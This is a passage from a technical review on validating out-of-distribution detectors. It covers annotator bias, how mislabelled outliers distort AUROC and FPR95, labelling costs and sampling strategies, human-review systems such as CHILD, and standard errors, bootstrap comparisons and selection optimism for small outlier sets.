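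The 1,200 out-of-scope requests are split into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A variant of the dataset has 250 for training. Larson and colleagues allowed at most four requests per prompt and kept all requests from one prompt in the same split. Otherwise, someone could tune a detector on one request and then test it on a near copy.

Later studies do not always keep these splits. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses the original test set of 4,500 ID and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, but notes that two earlier studies discarded the out-of-scope requests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set because its method does not train on labelled outliers. This leaves no real outliers for validation, and the results are not strictly comparable with those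 on the original 1,000 out-of-scope test requests.

### How suggested labels sway annotators

All the image projects above showed annotators some output from a model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports an earlier stage of Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, accepts that showing annotators the model's top 20 classes may bias them, but says that doing so also kept them from missing many objects.

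Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) measured the bias in *Label Smarter, Not Harder* by comparing how often annotators chose a class when it was suggested to them and when it was not. They also tested CleverLabel, their method for correcting the labels afterwards.

| Images | No suggestion shown | Suggestion shown | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
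| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| Mouse bones | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% |

The suggestion raised the rate by about 5 to 12 percentage points. These are averages, and most of the suggested classes were ones that annotators would have chosen anyway. The effect is larger for unlikely suggestions. If a share p of annotators would choose a class unprompted, Schmarje and colleagues model the share who accept it as a suggestion as

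acceptance = δ + (0.99 − δ) · p

where δ measures how readily people accept suggestions for that kind of image. It was about 0.10 for CIFAR-10, 0.36 for mouse bones and 0.58 for plankton. With δ = 0.36, a class that 20% of annotators would choose unprompted gets accepted by 0.36 + 0.63 × 0.20, or about 49%.

CleverLabel solves this equation for p and also adjusts for classes that people commonly confuse. It removed 20% to 65% of the bias. Solving for p works best with 20 or more annotations per image, which few outlier projects collect. Schmarje and colleagues recommend suggestions if a small bias is acceptable. Otherwise, they recommend suggestions only if these make labelling about three times faster and the correction is applied.

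Their annotators chose between classes rather than between ID and outlier, but a similar effect seems likely. Annotators who see a list of ImageNet classes beside a picture are encouraged to find one that fits, which would turn some outliers into ID samples. A description that names something outside ImageNet would turn some ID samples into outliers. Suggestions can also be right when the annotator is wrong. Volkov and colleagues report that on a set of difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, the annotators accepted or added its answer about half the time. This figure alone doesn't show how often the model corrected a mistake and how often it unduly influenced the annotators. Asking annotators for a verdict before they see the suggestion would at least record what they thought without it.

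### Why rare outliers are hard to label

Even careful annotators produce poor outlier labels when outliers are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and an annotator recognises 95% of the outliers (the sensitivity) and 98% of the ID samples (the specificity). The annotator correctly labels 95 of the 100 outliers, but also wrongly labels 198 of the 9,900 ID samples as outliers. The resulting outlier set has 293 inputs, of which only 95 are real outliers, a precision of 32%.

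Three annotators who vote do much better if their mistakes are independent. A majority wrongly labels an ID sample as an outlier only if at least two of the three make the same mistake:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The majority vote wrongly labels about 12 of the 9,900 ID samples as outliers and recognises 99 of the 100 real outliers, so the precision rises to 99/111, or 89%.

Real mistakes are correlated, because annotators share instructions and gaps in knowledge, and some pictures mislead nearly everyone. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two images would be easier for neural networks to classify. People were right 81% of the time, and their mistakes fell on the same pairs far more often than chance would predict, averaging 0.59 on a scale where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Volkov and colleagues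 warn that a majority vote reduces random errors but leaves shared biases in place. They cite a study of fine-grained categories in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

Voting can lose most of its benefit when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that every annotator mislabels the same 99 of the 198 false outliers, which are ID samples, while the other mistakes are independent. A majority vote would still get those 99 wrong, along with about three others, so the precision would be only about 49%. Adding more annotators could not raise it above about 50%, because those 99 images would remain in the set.

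Choosing the candidates well can help more. If 10% of the inputs were outliers instead of 1%, a single annotator with the same error rates would correctly flag 950 outliers and wrongly flag 180 inliers, for a precision of 84%. Starting from leftovers has this advantage, among others, since at least a quarter of the Fi-ImageNet-1k candidates were outliers. But leftovers may also be harder to judge, which would raise the error rates.

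### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Suppose a fraction e of the labelled outliers are really ID samples, drawn at random, and a detector's true AUROC is A. A random labelled outlier is real with probability 1 − e, and it then scores higher than a random ID sample with probability A. With probability e it is just another ID sample, which scores higher half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore

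measured AUROC = (1 − e)A + 0.5e

Take two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80.

| Labels | e | Better detector | Worse detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Three independent annotators | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| One annotator | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Random label errors shrink every gap between detectors to 1 − e times its true size, but the better detector should still score higher on average. In a small outlier set, chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap. A user can estimate e by rechecking a random part of the set, then solve the formula for A.

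The ID samples can be mislabelled too. If a random fraction f of them are really outliers, the gap is multiplied by 1 − e − f. For ImageNet, f is at most about 0.04 if Volkov and colleagues' count is right. For OpenImage-O, the source of OpenOOD's ImageNet validation outliers, e is about 0.05. Random errors at these rates would reduce a gap of 0.10 to 0.09, which is a minor problem.

Mistaken labels are rarely random, as the Places set shows. If the 59.5% of Places images that contain ImageNet objects were like ordinary ID samples, even a perfect detector would accept 95% of them, giving an FPR95 of about 57%. But Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 25.3% with their strongest classifier and the best of 21 detectors. That detector therefore accepted at most about 43% of the images with ImageNet objects and rejected the rest as outliers. One likely reason is that the ImageNet object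 is often small or in the background.

Errors on such borderline images can reverse the order of two detectors. The general formula is

measured AUROC = (1 − e)A + eQ

where Q is the probability that a mislabelled image scores higher than an ordinary ID sample. Random errors give Q = 0.5 for every detector, but borderline images can give each detector a different Q. Suppose that 30% of the labelled outliers contain an ID object in the background. The better detector recognises these objects, so it has A = 0.90 and Q = 0.5. The worse one misses them and gives the images high outlier scores, so it has A = 0.85 and Q = 0.8.

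- Better detector: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- Worse detector: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.835

The worse detector scores higher because the benchmark rewards it for failing to recognise familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the real example of a picture of a flying fox in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, so its detector accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

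They also removed the images with ImageNet objects from their Species sample, which lowered FPR95 by 33.2 percentage points for the Mahalanobis detector but by only 25.6 for the maximum softmax probability. The wrong labels had made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage look smaller than it was. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 full outlier sets with the cleaned samples from the NINCO project, and the detector with the lowest FPR95 changed in seven cases. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each, so chance probably explains some of these changes.

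### What dropping unclear images hides

Both NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k leave out images that the annotators could not settle. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results describe only clear cases, and a deployed detector will also receive unclear ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues dropped 980 ambiguous images, more than the 655 outliers they kept. If all 980 were outliers, the detector that had an FPR95 of 65.0% on the 655 could have an FPR95 anywhere from 26% to 86% on all 1,635, depending on how many of the 980 it accepted.

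The unclear images may also be the most useful ones for comparing detectors. Meding and colleagues tested 11 very different classifiers on the ImageNet validation images. Nearly all of them got the same 46.0% right and the same 11.5% wrong, which left 42.5% for telling them apart. With the very easy and very hard images removed, the classifiers differed much more than they had seemed to. The study covered classification rather than outlier detection, and an image that is unclear to people is not always of middling difficulty for a network. Still, several detectors may get nearly the same AUROC on a validation set with only obvious outliers, even if they would behave quite differently in use.

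Alternatively, the user can keep the unclear images as a separate group and choose a detector three times, once counting them as outliers, once counting them as ID samples and once leaving them out. If the same detector wins each time, the unclear labels do not affect the choice. Otherwise, the labelling rule needs more work before the tuning result is reliable.

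## What labelling costs and which samples to label

Outliers are usually rare, so most labels go to ID samples. If a share p of inputs are outliers, finding k of them by labelling random inputs takes k/p labels on average. Finding 20 outliers therefore takes about 2,000 labels when 1% of inputs are outliers, and 20,000 when 0.1% are. At the 1% rate, a random batch of 2,000 has roughly a one-in-six chance of containing 15 outliers or fewer, and a user who wants to be 95% sure of finding at least 20 needs about 2,800 labels.

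Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the same 1/p factor for measuring performance. With random sampling, the number of labels needed to measure what share of a rare class a classifier catches grows in proportion to 1/p, because only the rare cases provide information about that share. The number needed to measure overall accuracy does not depend on how rare the class is.

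### What a label costs

The total cost is the number of inputs times the annotators per input times the price per judgement. In the 2020 study *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, nine annotators earned $0.08 each for picking an image's labels from a short list. At that rate, labelling 2,000 images would cost $1,440. If 1% of the images were outliers, that would be $72 for each of the 20 outliers found. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each outlier would cost $720.

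Simpler questions are cheaper. In the same study, annotators earned $0.20 for ticking the images in a grid of 48 that contained one named class, which is less than half a cent per image. But labelling an image as an outlier requires ruling out every class. The study needed the grids to produce the short lists, and the two stages together cost about $11,800 for 10,000 images, or $1.18 per image. About 10% of the grid responses were too poor to use.

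Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated the labelling of two large datasets and could afford only one annotator per image. Labelling ImageNet's training images cost $24,000, and using ten annotators per image would have cost $240,000. Labelling about 83,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, cost $10,000, or 12 cents per image. On average, the single annotator found only 62% of the object classes in a COCO image. Missing an object can cause an annotator to wrongly label an ID image as an outlier.

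These are prices for crowd workers, and specialists cost far more. Suppose a specialist charges $120 an hour and judges one image a minute. Labelling 2,000 images once each would then take 33 hours and cost $4,000, or $200 per outlier.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label text cheaply. Xu, Yao and colleagues tested them in *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) on networks of linked documents, treating some topics as ID and the rest as outliers. They gave a model the names of the ID topics and a document's text, and told it to answer with one of the topics or "none". Labelling 200 documents cost $0.02 with GPT-4o-mini, $0.03 with DeepSeek-V3 and $3.70 with GPT-4.

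Xu and colleagues report each model's AUROC and the share of documents it labelled as outliers. Because each label is yes or no, these two figures are enough to calculate the counts below, which cover 200 documents from each of two collections of scientific papers. The long prompt explained what an outlier was and told the model to answer "none" when unsure.

| Collection | Model and prompt | Outliers recognised | ID samples called outliers | Correct labels |
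|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | GPT-4o-mini, short | 1 of 84 | 0 of 116 | 58.5% |
| PubMed | GPT-4o-mini, long | 65 of 84 | 8 of 116 | 86.5% |
| PubMed | DeepSeek-V3, long | 82 of 84 | 12 of 116 | 93.0% |
| Cora | GPT-4o-mini, long | 81 of 112 | 22 of 88 | 73.5% |
| Cora | DeepSeek-V3, long | 97 of 112 | 43 of 88 | 71.0% |

The prompt mattered more than the choice of model on PubMed, and neither model did well on Cora. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

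When outliers are rare, most of the inputs a model flags as outliers will be false positives, as with a single human annotator, but the model is still useful as a first filter. With DeepSeek-V3's PubMed error rates, people screening 2,000 inputs with 20 outliers would check only about 224 flagged inputs, including nearly all of the real outliers. With its Cora error rates, they would check about 985. Xu and colleagues instead used a filter to remove likely outliers, so that their human labels went to ID samples for training. On a network of Wikipedia articles, this raised the ID share of the labelled samples from 37% to 89%. In both uses, nobody checks the inputs that the filter removes, so its mistakes among them go unnoticed.

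### Random, highest-scoring and near-threshold samples

A user who has a detector can also use its scores to choose which samples to label. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) compares ways of doing this and uses the labels to train a new detector. The unlabelled pool was 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% outliers, which were pictures of textures. The table shows what each method found with 100 labels. The last row is the expected result of random sampling.

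| Images labelled | CIFAR-10 | Noisy CIFAR-10 | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 |
| Nearest the threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| A mix of both | 25 | 51 | 24 |
| Random | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Labelling the samples with the highest scores found four times as many outliers as random sampling would have. However, these are the outliers that the detector already detects best, so they make an easy test. More than half of the labels went to noisy images, which count as in-distribution if only new classes are treated as outliers.

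Labelling images near the threshold found no more outliers than random sampling would have. These images show whether the threshold should move a little, but they reveal almost nothing about outliers that the detector confidently accepts. Random sampling requires many labels, but it is the only one of these methods that finds outliers in their natural proportions.

### How selective labelling favours one detector

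Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers. Detector A flags 400 inputs, including 60 of the outliers. Detector B also flags 400, including 70 of the outliers, so it is better. To save money, the user labels only the inputs that A flagged.

| Outliers flagged by | True number | Found among A's flags | Found in a random tenth of the rest | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 40 | 40 | | 40 |
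| A only | 20 | 20 | | 20 |
| B only | 30 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The user finds 60 outliers. A caught all of them, because the user labelled only samples that A flagged, and B caught 40. A therefore appears to catch 100% of outliers and B only 67%, although the true figures are 60% and 70%. Labelling more of A's flags would not help, because A did not flag the other 40 outliers.

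The remedy is to label some of the inputs that A accepted as well, choosing them at random with a known probability. Each labelled outlier then gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection:

estimated share caught = (total weight of the outliers caught) / (total weight of all labelled outliers)

If the user labels a random tenth of the 9,600 accepted inputs, they can expect to find four more outliers, each with a weight of 10. The total weight is then 60 + 4 × 10 = 100. A catches 60 of this, and B catches 40 + 3 × 10 = 70, so both estimates are right. This takes 1,360 labels instead of 10,000.

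The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. If the random tenth contained two outliers that B caught and two that it missed, B would get 60% and tie with A. Each of these four outliers moves B's result by 10 percentage points, so a larger random share may be worth labelling. Marchant and Rubinstein reduce this noise by labelling in batches and using each batch to update the selection probabilities, so that later labels go where they are most informative.

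Weighting only works if every input that could affect the result had some chance of selection, a condition that Marchant and Rubinstein also state. An outlier with no chance of selection would need a weight of 1/0. If a language model has already removed some inputs, or the system never stored them, reweighting the other labels cannot show what was among them. The user also has to record the selection probabilities when sampling, since they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

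To compare only A and B at these thresholds, the user can instead label every sample that either one flags, which takes at most 760 labels here. This finds 90 outliers, of which A caught 60 and B caught 70. Dividing by 90 rather than the full 100 overstates the share each detector catches, but still correctly ranks B above A. The labels would not show whether a third detector caught any of the 10 outliers that A and B both missed.

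### Labelling while the detector runs

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses weighted labels to adjust the threshold of a running detector, aiming to accept no more than 5% of outliers. An expert labels every input the detector flags and a random 20% of those it accepts. Outliers from the random group get a weight of five.

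After each input, the system estimates the share of outliers that each possible threshold would accept and adds a safety margin to each estimate. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the estimate plus margin at or below 5%. The margin has to hold for all thresholds and at all times simultaneously, because the system checks again after every input and would otherwise eventually act on an estimate that is too low by chance. In the experiments, the version without a margin exceeded the 5% limit.

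At first the margin alone is more than 5%, so the expert has to label everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how long this lasts on simulated scores. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Share of outliers | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Outliers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

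The system needed about 354 labelled outliers before it could accept any input by itself, however rare outliers were. If they made up 1% of inputs, an expert would have to label about 35,000 inputs to find that many. The guarantee also assumes that the kind of outlier stays the same. To handle changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent outliers, which lets the system respond faster but widens the margin of error.

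In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) also retrain the score itself on the outliers collected so far. This let the detector accept many more ID samples at the same 5% limit. But when the outliers changed from scenery to CIFAR-100 images, the retrained score at first let more of them through than a fixed score did, because it had been fitted to the scenery. They prove their guarantee for a version that sets the threshold using only outliers collected after the latest retraining, but their experiments use the same outliers for retraining and for setting the threshold. They also assume that the experts make no mistakes.

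### CHILD and its cap on physician reviews

Neither of these systems has a fixed limit on the number of labels, but *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for hospitals, where physicians have little time and may review at most 5% of the images. The images arrive one at a time, with ID samples and outliers mixed together, and the system has to decide whether to request a review of each image without seeing later ones.

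CHILD works on top of an existing detector. It uses a standard method to split all the scores so far into a high and a low group at the cut where the groups differ most. It then sends a new image for review if its score falls in a narrow band just on the ID side of the cut. Ye and colleagues chose that side because accepting an outlier is more dangerous than rejecting an ID image.

The physician gives a diagnosis or says whether the image is within the classifier's intended scope, without needing to know the classifier's list of classes. The system turns the answer into a label by checking that list. In one test, melanoma is on the list and therefore ID, while basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, is an outlier. Labels based on a diagnosis follow the new-class rule and labels based on scope follow the intended-use rule, so a hospital should ask physicians for only one kind of answer.

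CHILD stores the features of the reviewed images and uses them to correct later scores, without retraining anything. With s as the original score, the correction is

new score = s − 0.08 × (D + H)

Here D is the new image's similarity to the closest reviewed ID sample minus its similarity to the closest reviewed outlier. H is 0 if both similarities are below 0.8. Otherwise, H is 1 if the ID sample is closer and −1 if the outlier is closer. An image that closely resembles a known outlier therefore gets a higher score.

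Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two collections of skin images (ISIC-4 and Skin-40) and two of tissue slides (NCT-CRC and BreakHis). They used the datasets' labels in place of physicians' answers. The table gives FPR95 for the same underlying detector without reviews, with reviews of random images, and with reviews of images selected by CHILD.

| Images | No reviews | Random reviews | CHILD's selection |
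|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin-40 | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| NCT-CRC | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| BreakHis | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| **Average** | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

The average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Nearly all of the improvement in FPR95 came from ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC, and the detector still accepted most outliers in the other two collections. The physicians' answers were important. When Ye and colleagues replaced them with the model's own guesses, average FPR95 was 70.4%. The choice of images mattered much less. Reviewing randomly chosen images gave about four-fifths of the average improvement and did better on NCT-CRC, although results on two collections got worse. On ISIC-4, AUROC levelled off once physicians had reviewed about 1% of the images.

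CHILD's reviews would make a poor outlier validation set, because images outside the band are never selected and weighting cannot correct for their absence. A hospital could reserve some of its reviews for random images, but this would yield few outliers. In a stream of 10,000 images with 1% outliers, the cap allows 500 reviews, and even 500 random reviews would find only about five outliers.

### Cleaning the ID reference set

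Labels can also improve the set of ID samples used to set the threshold. A collection of past inputs often contains a few unnoticed outliers, and their high scores push the threshold up. Suppose a user has 1,000 past inputs and sets the threshold so that 20 of them score above it, expecting a false alarm rate of 2%. If 10 of those 20 are really outliers, the true rate is about 1%, and the detector misses outliers that the intended threshold would have caught.

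Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study this problem for conformal detection, which flags a new input if its p-value is no larger than the chosen false alarm rate α:

p-value = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + size of the reference set)

With a clean reference set, the false alarm rate is at most the target α. To clean a contaminated set, Bashari and colleagues label the 50 highest-scoring samples and remove only the confirmed outliers. They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10 and six sets of outlier images. The results below are for a reference set with 3% outliers and a target α of 1%.

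| Reference set | False alarm rate | Outliers detected, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Confirmed outliers removed from the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Highest 3% of scores removed without labelling | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Only the ID samples among 50 random labels | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Labelling 50 samples gave nearly the full benefit of a perfectly clean set. At the crowd rate of $0.72 per sample for nine judgements, this would cost $36. Removing the highest-scoring samples without labelling them detected the most outliers, but only because it also removed ID samples, which raised the false alarm rate to nearly three times the intended level. With the small random set of 50 samples, the p-value can never be lower than 1/51 (about 2%), which is too high to flag anything.

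The benefit is smaller when the user tolerates more false alarms. At a target false alarm rate of 3%, even with a perfectly clean set, the detector found only 1.24 times as many outliers as with the uncleaned one. The method's theory also requires the number of labels to be at most α times the size of the reference set plus one, so 50 labels at α = 1% require about 5,000 reference samples.

Labelling the highest-scoring samples works well here because only the top of the score distribution affects the threshold. But this cleans the reference set only for the detector that supplied the scores. If detector A's scores decide which samples to check, outliers that A misses stay in the reference set, and those that detector B scores highly will raise B's threshold. A user comparing the two should check the highest-scoring samples from each and remove the confirmed outliers from a shared reference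 set.

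## How precisely a small set can measure a detector

When each outlier costs hundreds of dollars to find, a user may have only 20 or 100 of them. A detector's AUROC or FPR95 on such a set is an estimate, and another set of the same size from the same source would give a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from set to set. About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two.

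A standard error covers only the variation due to random sampling. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014) describes this as precision rather than accuracy. If the validation outliers come from an unrepresentative source, the estimate of the detector's performance can be precise and still wrong for the outliers that arrive in use.

### The standard error of FPR95

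At a fixed threshold, the detector either accepts an outlier or flags it, so FPR95 behaves like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true FPR95 is p and the set has n outliers, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 30% and 100 outliers, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the measured FPR95 will usually be between 21% and 39%. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that it can never exceed 1/(2√n), so its upper limit is known before running a detector.

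The formula assumes a fixed threshold, but users estimate it from ID samples. If exactly 95% of 1,000 ID samples pass, the share of future ID samples that pass has a standard error of 0.7 points. The effect on FPR95 depends on how many outliers score close to the threshold. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 ID images, which reduces the standard error to 0.1 points.

### The standard error of AUROC

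AUROC compares pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each outlier appears in many of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that accounts for this. For a true AUROC of A, n_O outliers and n_I ID samples,

standard error = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_O − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_I − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_O · n_I) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random outliers both score higher than one random ID sample. Q₂ is the probability that one random outlier scores higher than two random ID samples. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changed across several common distributions. They therefore suggest two approximations that need only A:

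Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, tested on 100 outliers and 1,000 ID samples, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so the three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.81 and 42.6. Their sum divided by 100,000 is 0.000435, and the square root is 0.021, or 2.1 points.

Nearly all of this comes from the last term, and the number of ID samples almost cancels out of it. With many ID samples, the formula reduces to

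standard error ≈ √((Q₂ − A²)/n_O)

Using 10,000 ID samples instead of 1,000 leaves the error at 2.1 points, while using 400 outliers instead of 100 lowers it to 1.1. This is because AUROC is the average, over all outliers, of the share of ID samples that score below that outlier. More ID samples make each share more exact, but there are still only 100 shares to average.

The table gives the standard errors with plenty of ID samples, along with the range that should contain about 95% of estimates.

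| Outliers | Error at AUROC 0.90 | Usual range | Error at FPR95 of 30% | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 points | 0.81 to 0.99 | 10 points | 10% to 50% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 0.86 to 0.94 | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |
| 655 | 0.8 points | 0.88 to 0.92 | 1.8 points | 26% to 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.89 to 0.91 | 1.4 points | 27% to 33% |

FPR95 has the larger errors because each outlier counts as either 0 or 1. It isn't necessarily worse for choosing a detector, since the gaps between detectors are often larger in FPR95 too.

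The AUROC ranges are rough for very small sets. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, the estimates were skewed towards 0.5, especially when the true value was close to 1. By their rule of thumb, 20 outliers at an AUROC of 0.90 are slightly too few for a symmetric range.

The approximations can also fail when a set mixes very easy and very hard outliers. Suppose a detector scores 90% of outliers above every ID sample and the other 10% below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.90, but with 100 outliers the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3.0 points instead of 2.1. When there are many ID samples, this is the largest standard error possible for that AUROC and number of outliers.

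### Comparing detectors on the same outliers

Hanley and McNeil also calculated that an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 outliers and 176 ID samples for each detector. For AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.925, it requires 960 of each. These figures assume a separate sample for each detector. Running the second detector on the same images takes little extra work, needs no new labels, and makes the comparison more precise.

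The precision improves because the two detectors share much of their error. If a set happens to contain unusually many hard outliers, both AUROCs will be too low, but the difference between them may be about right. If both have the same standard error and their errors have correlation r, then

standard error of the difference = standard error × √(2(1 − r))

With 100 outliers and two detectors at an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.9 points if their errors are independent and 0.9 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. A two-point gap would be less than one standard error in the first case and more than two in the second. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for finding this correlation from the scores.

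Suppose that, when FPR95 is measured on 100 outliers, detector A accepts 30 and detector B accepts 24, including 20 that both accept. The detectors agree on those 20 and on the 66 that both flag, so the difference comes from the 10 outliers that only A accepts and the 4 that only B accepts. The standard error of the six-point difference is √(14 − 6²/100)/100, or 3.7 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give 6.3 points, because it ignores the sampling error that cancels when both detectors are tested on the same outliers.

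### A paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the error without a formula, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing one. For two detectors it works as follows.

1. Store both detectors' scores for every outlier and every ID sample.
2. Draw outliers at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Do the same with the ID samples.
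3. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this one draw and subtract one from the other. For FPR95, first reset each detector's threshold using the ID samples in the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 2,000 times.
5. Sort the 2,000 differences and discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The remaining range is an approximate 95% interval for the true difference.

An interval from −0.5 to 4.5 points includes zero, so the set does not show which detector is better. Both detectors must use the same draw in step 3, because the error they share would not cancel with separate draws. The pROC package for R can run this kind of comparison, and *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID* is a medical example of its use.

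With more than two candidates, the user can also record which one wins each draw. A candidate that wins 90% of the draws is a much safer choice than one that wins 30%. But the bootstrap can only reuse outliers already in the set, so if a set of 20 contains no fish, none of the draws will contain one.

### Near-duplicates and images from one patient

All the formulas so far assume that the outliers are independent. Ten frames from one video or five photographs of one patient's skin are not independent, because a detector tends to accept or flag them together. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions.

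If the set consists of groups of m images, and ρ is the correlation between results for two images in the same group, then n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 images from 20 patients and ρ = 0.5, this is 100/3, or 33. The standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 is then 3.6 points rather than 2.1. If each patient's five images were exact copies, the set would be worth only 20.

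Images of the same class can also form groups if the user wants to know how a detector handles classes outside the set. NINCO has about 92 images per class. If ρ within a class were just 0.1, its 5,879 images would give about the same precision as 580 independent ones. With the same ρ, the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k would be equivalent to about 640, because it has little more than one image per class. For a fixed labelling budget, a few images from each of many classes are therefore usually more informative than many images from a few classes.

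The bootstrap can take groups into account by drawing whole patients, videos or classes in step 2 instead of single images.

### The Fi-ImageNet-1k subsampling experiment

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how much results vary for a dataset the size of theirs. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other outlier datasets for ImageNet. For each of eight classifiers and each dataset, they picked the detector with the lowest FPR95 on the full dataset and used it on every subset.

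The average over the draws was within 0.13 points of the full dataset's FPR95 in all 112 combinations. A small set therefore makes the FPR95 of a fixed detector noisier but does not bias it. With the strongest classifier, the standard deviation of the draws ranged from 0.43 points on the plant photographs, where FPR95 was 1.2%, to 1.89 points on a dataset where it was 48.2%. These figures closely match the formula for FPR95, after a correction for drawing from a limited pool. The correction matters most for small datasets. ImageNet-O has only 2,000 images, so two subsets of 655 often share many of them. The standard deviation of its draws was 1.23 points, but it would be about 1.5 for fresh sets of 655.

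Rozumnyi and colleagues also ranked all 21 detectors on every draw. The average rank correlation with the full dataset was between 0.95 and 1.00 across classifiers and datasets, where 1 means an identical order. Much of this agreement comes from detectors that are clearly bad, so it does not show that 655 outliers are enough to choose a detector. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with the strongest classifier, ASH had an FPR95 of 87.2% and another detector 84.7%, and almost any sample would put these two near the bottom. At the top, two versions of the Mahalanobis detector tied at 65.0%, and 11 of the 21 detectors were within three points of each other. The standard error for a single detector there is 1.9 points, so they do not claim to have established which of the leading detectors is best.

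FPR95 varied by 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets, depending on the classifier, but on average by only 1.4 to 1.8 points between draws from one dataset. Once a user has several hundred outliers from one source, adding more from that source will not remove the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of dataset.

### Why the winner looks too good

The validation result of the candidate that wins the tuning loop usually overstates its performance, partly because of luck. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to approve updates to clinical models, notes that the result would be unbiased for a single model fixed in advance. The average overstatement, called optimism, is easiest to derive for two equally good candidates.

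Let their errors be a and b, each with standard error σ. The candidate with the larger error wins, and that error is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first part averages zero. If the errors are normally distributed with correlation r, then a − b has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), and |a − b| averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that. The optimism is half of this average, or about 0.56 × σ√(1 − r).

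With K equally good candidates, the same argument gives

optimism = c_K × σ × √(1 − r)

where c_K is the average maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor √(1 − r) appears because an error that all candidates share raises or lowers them together and cannot help any one of them win.

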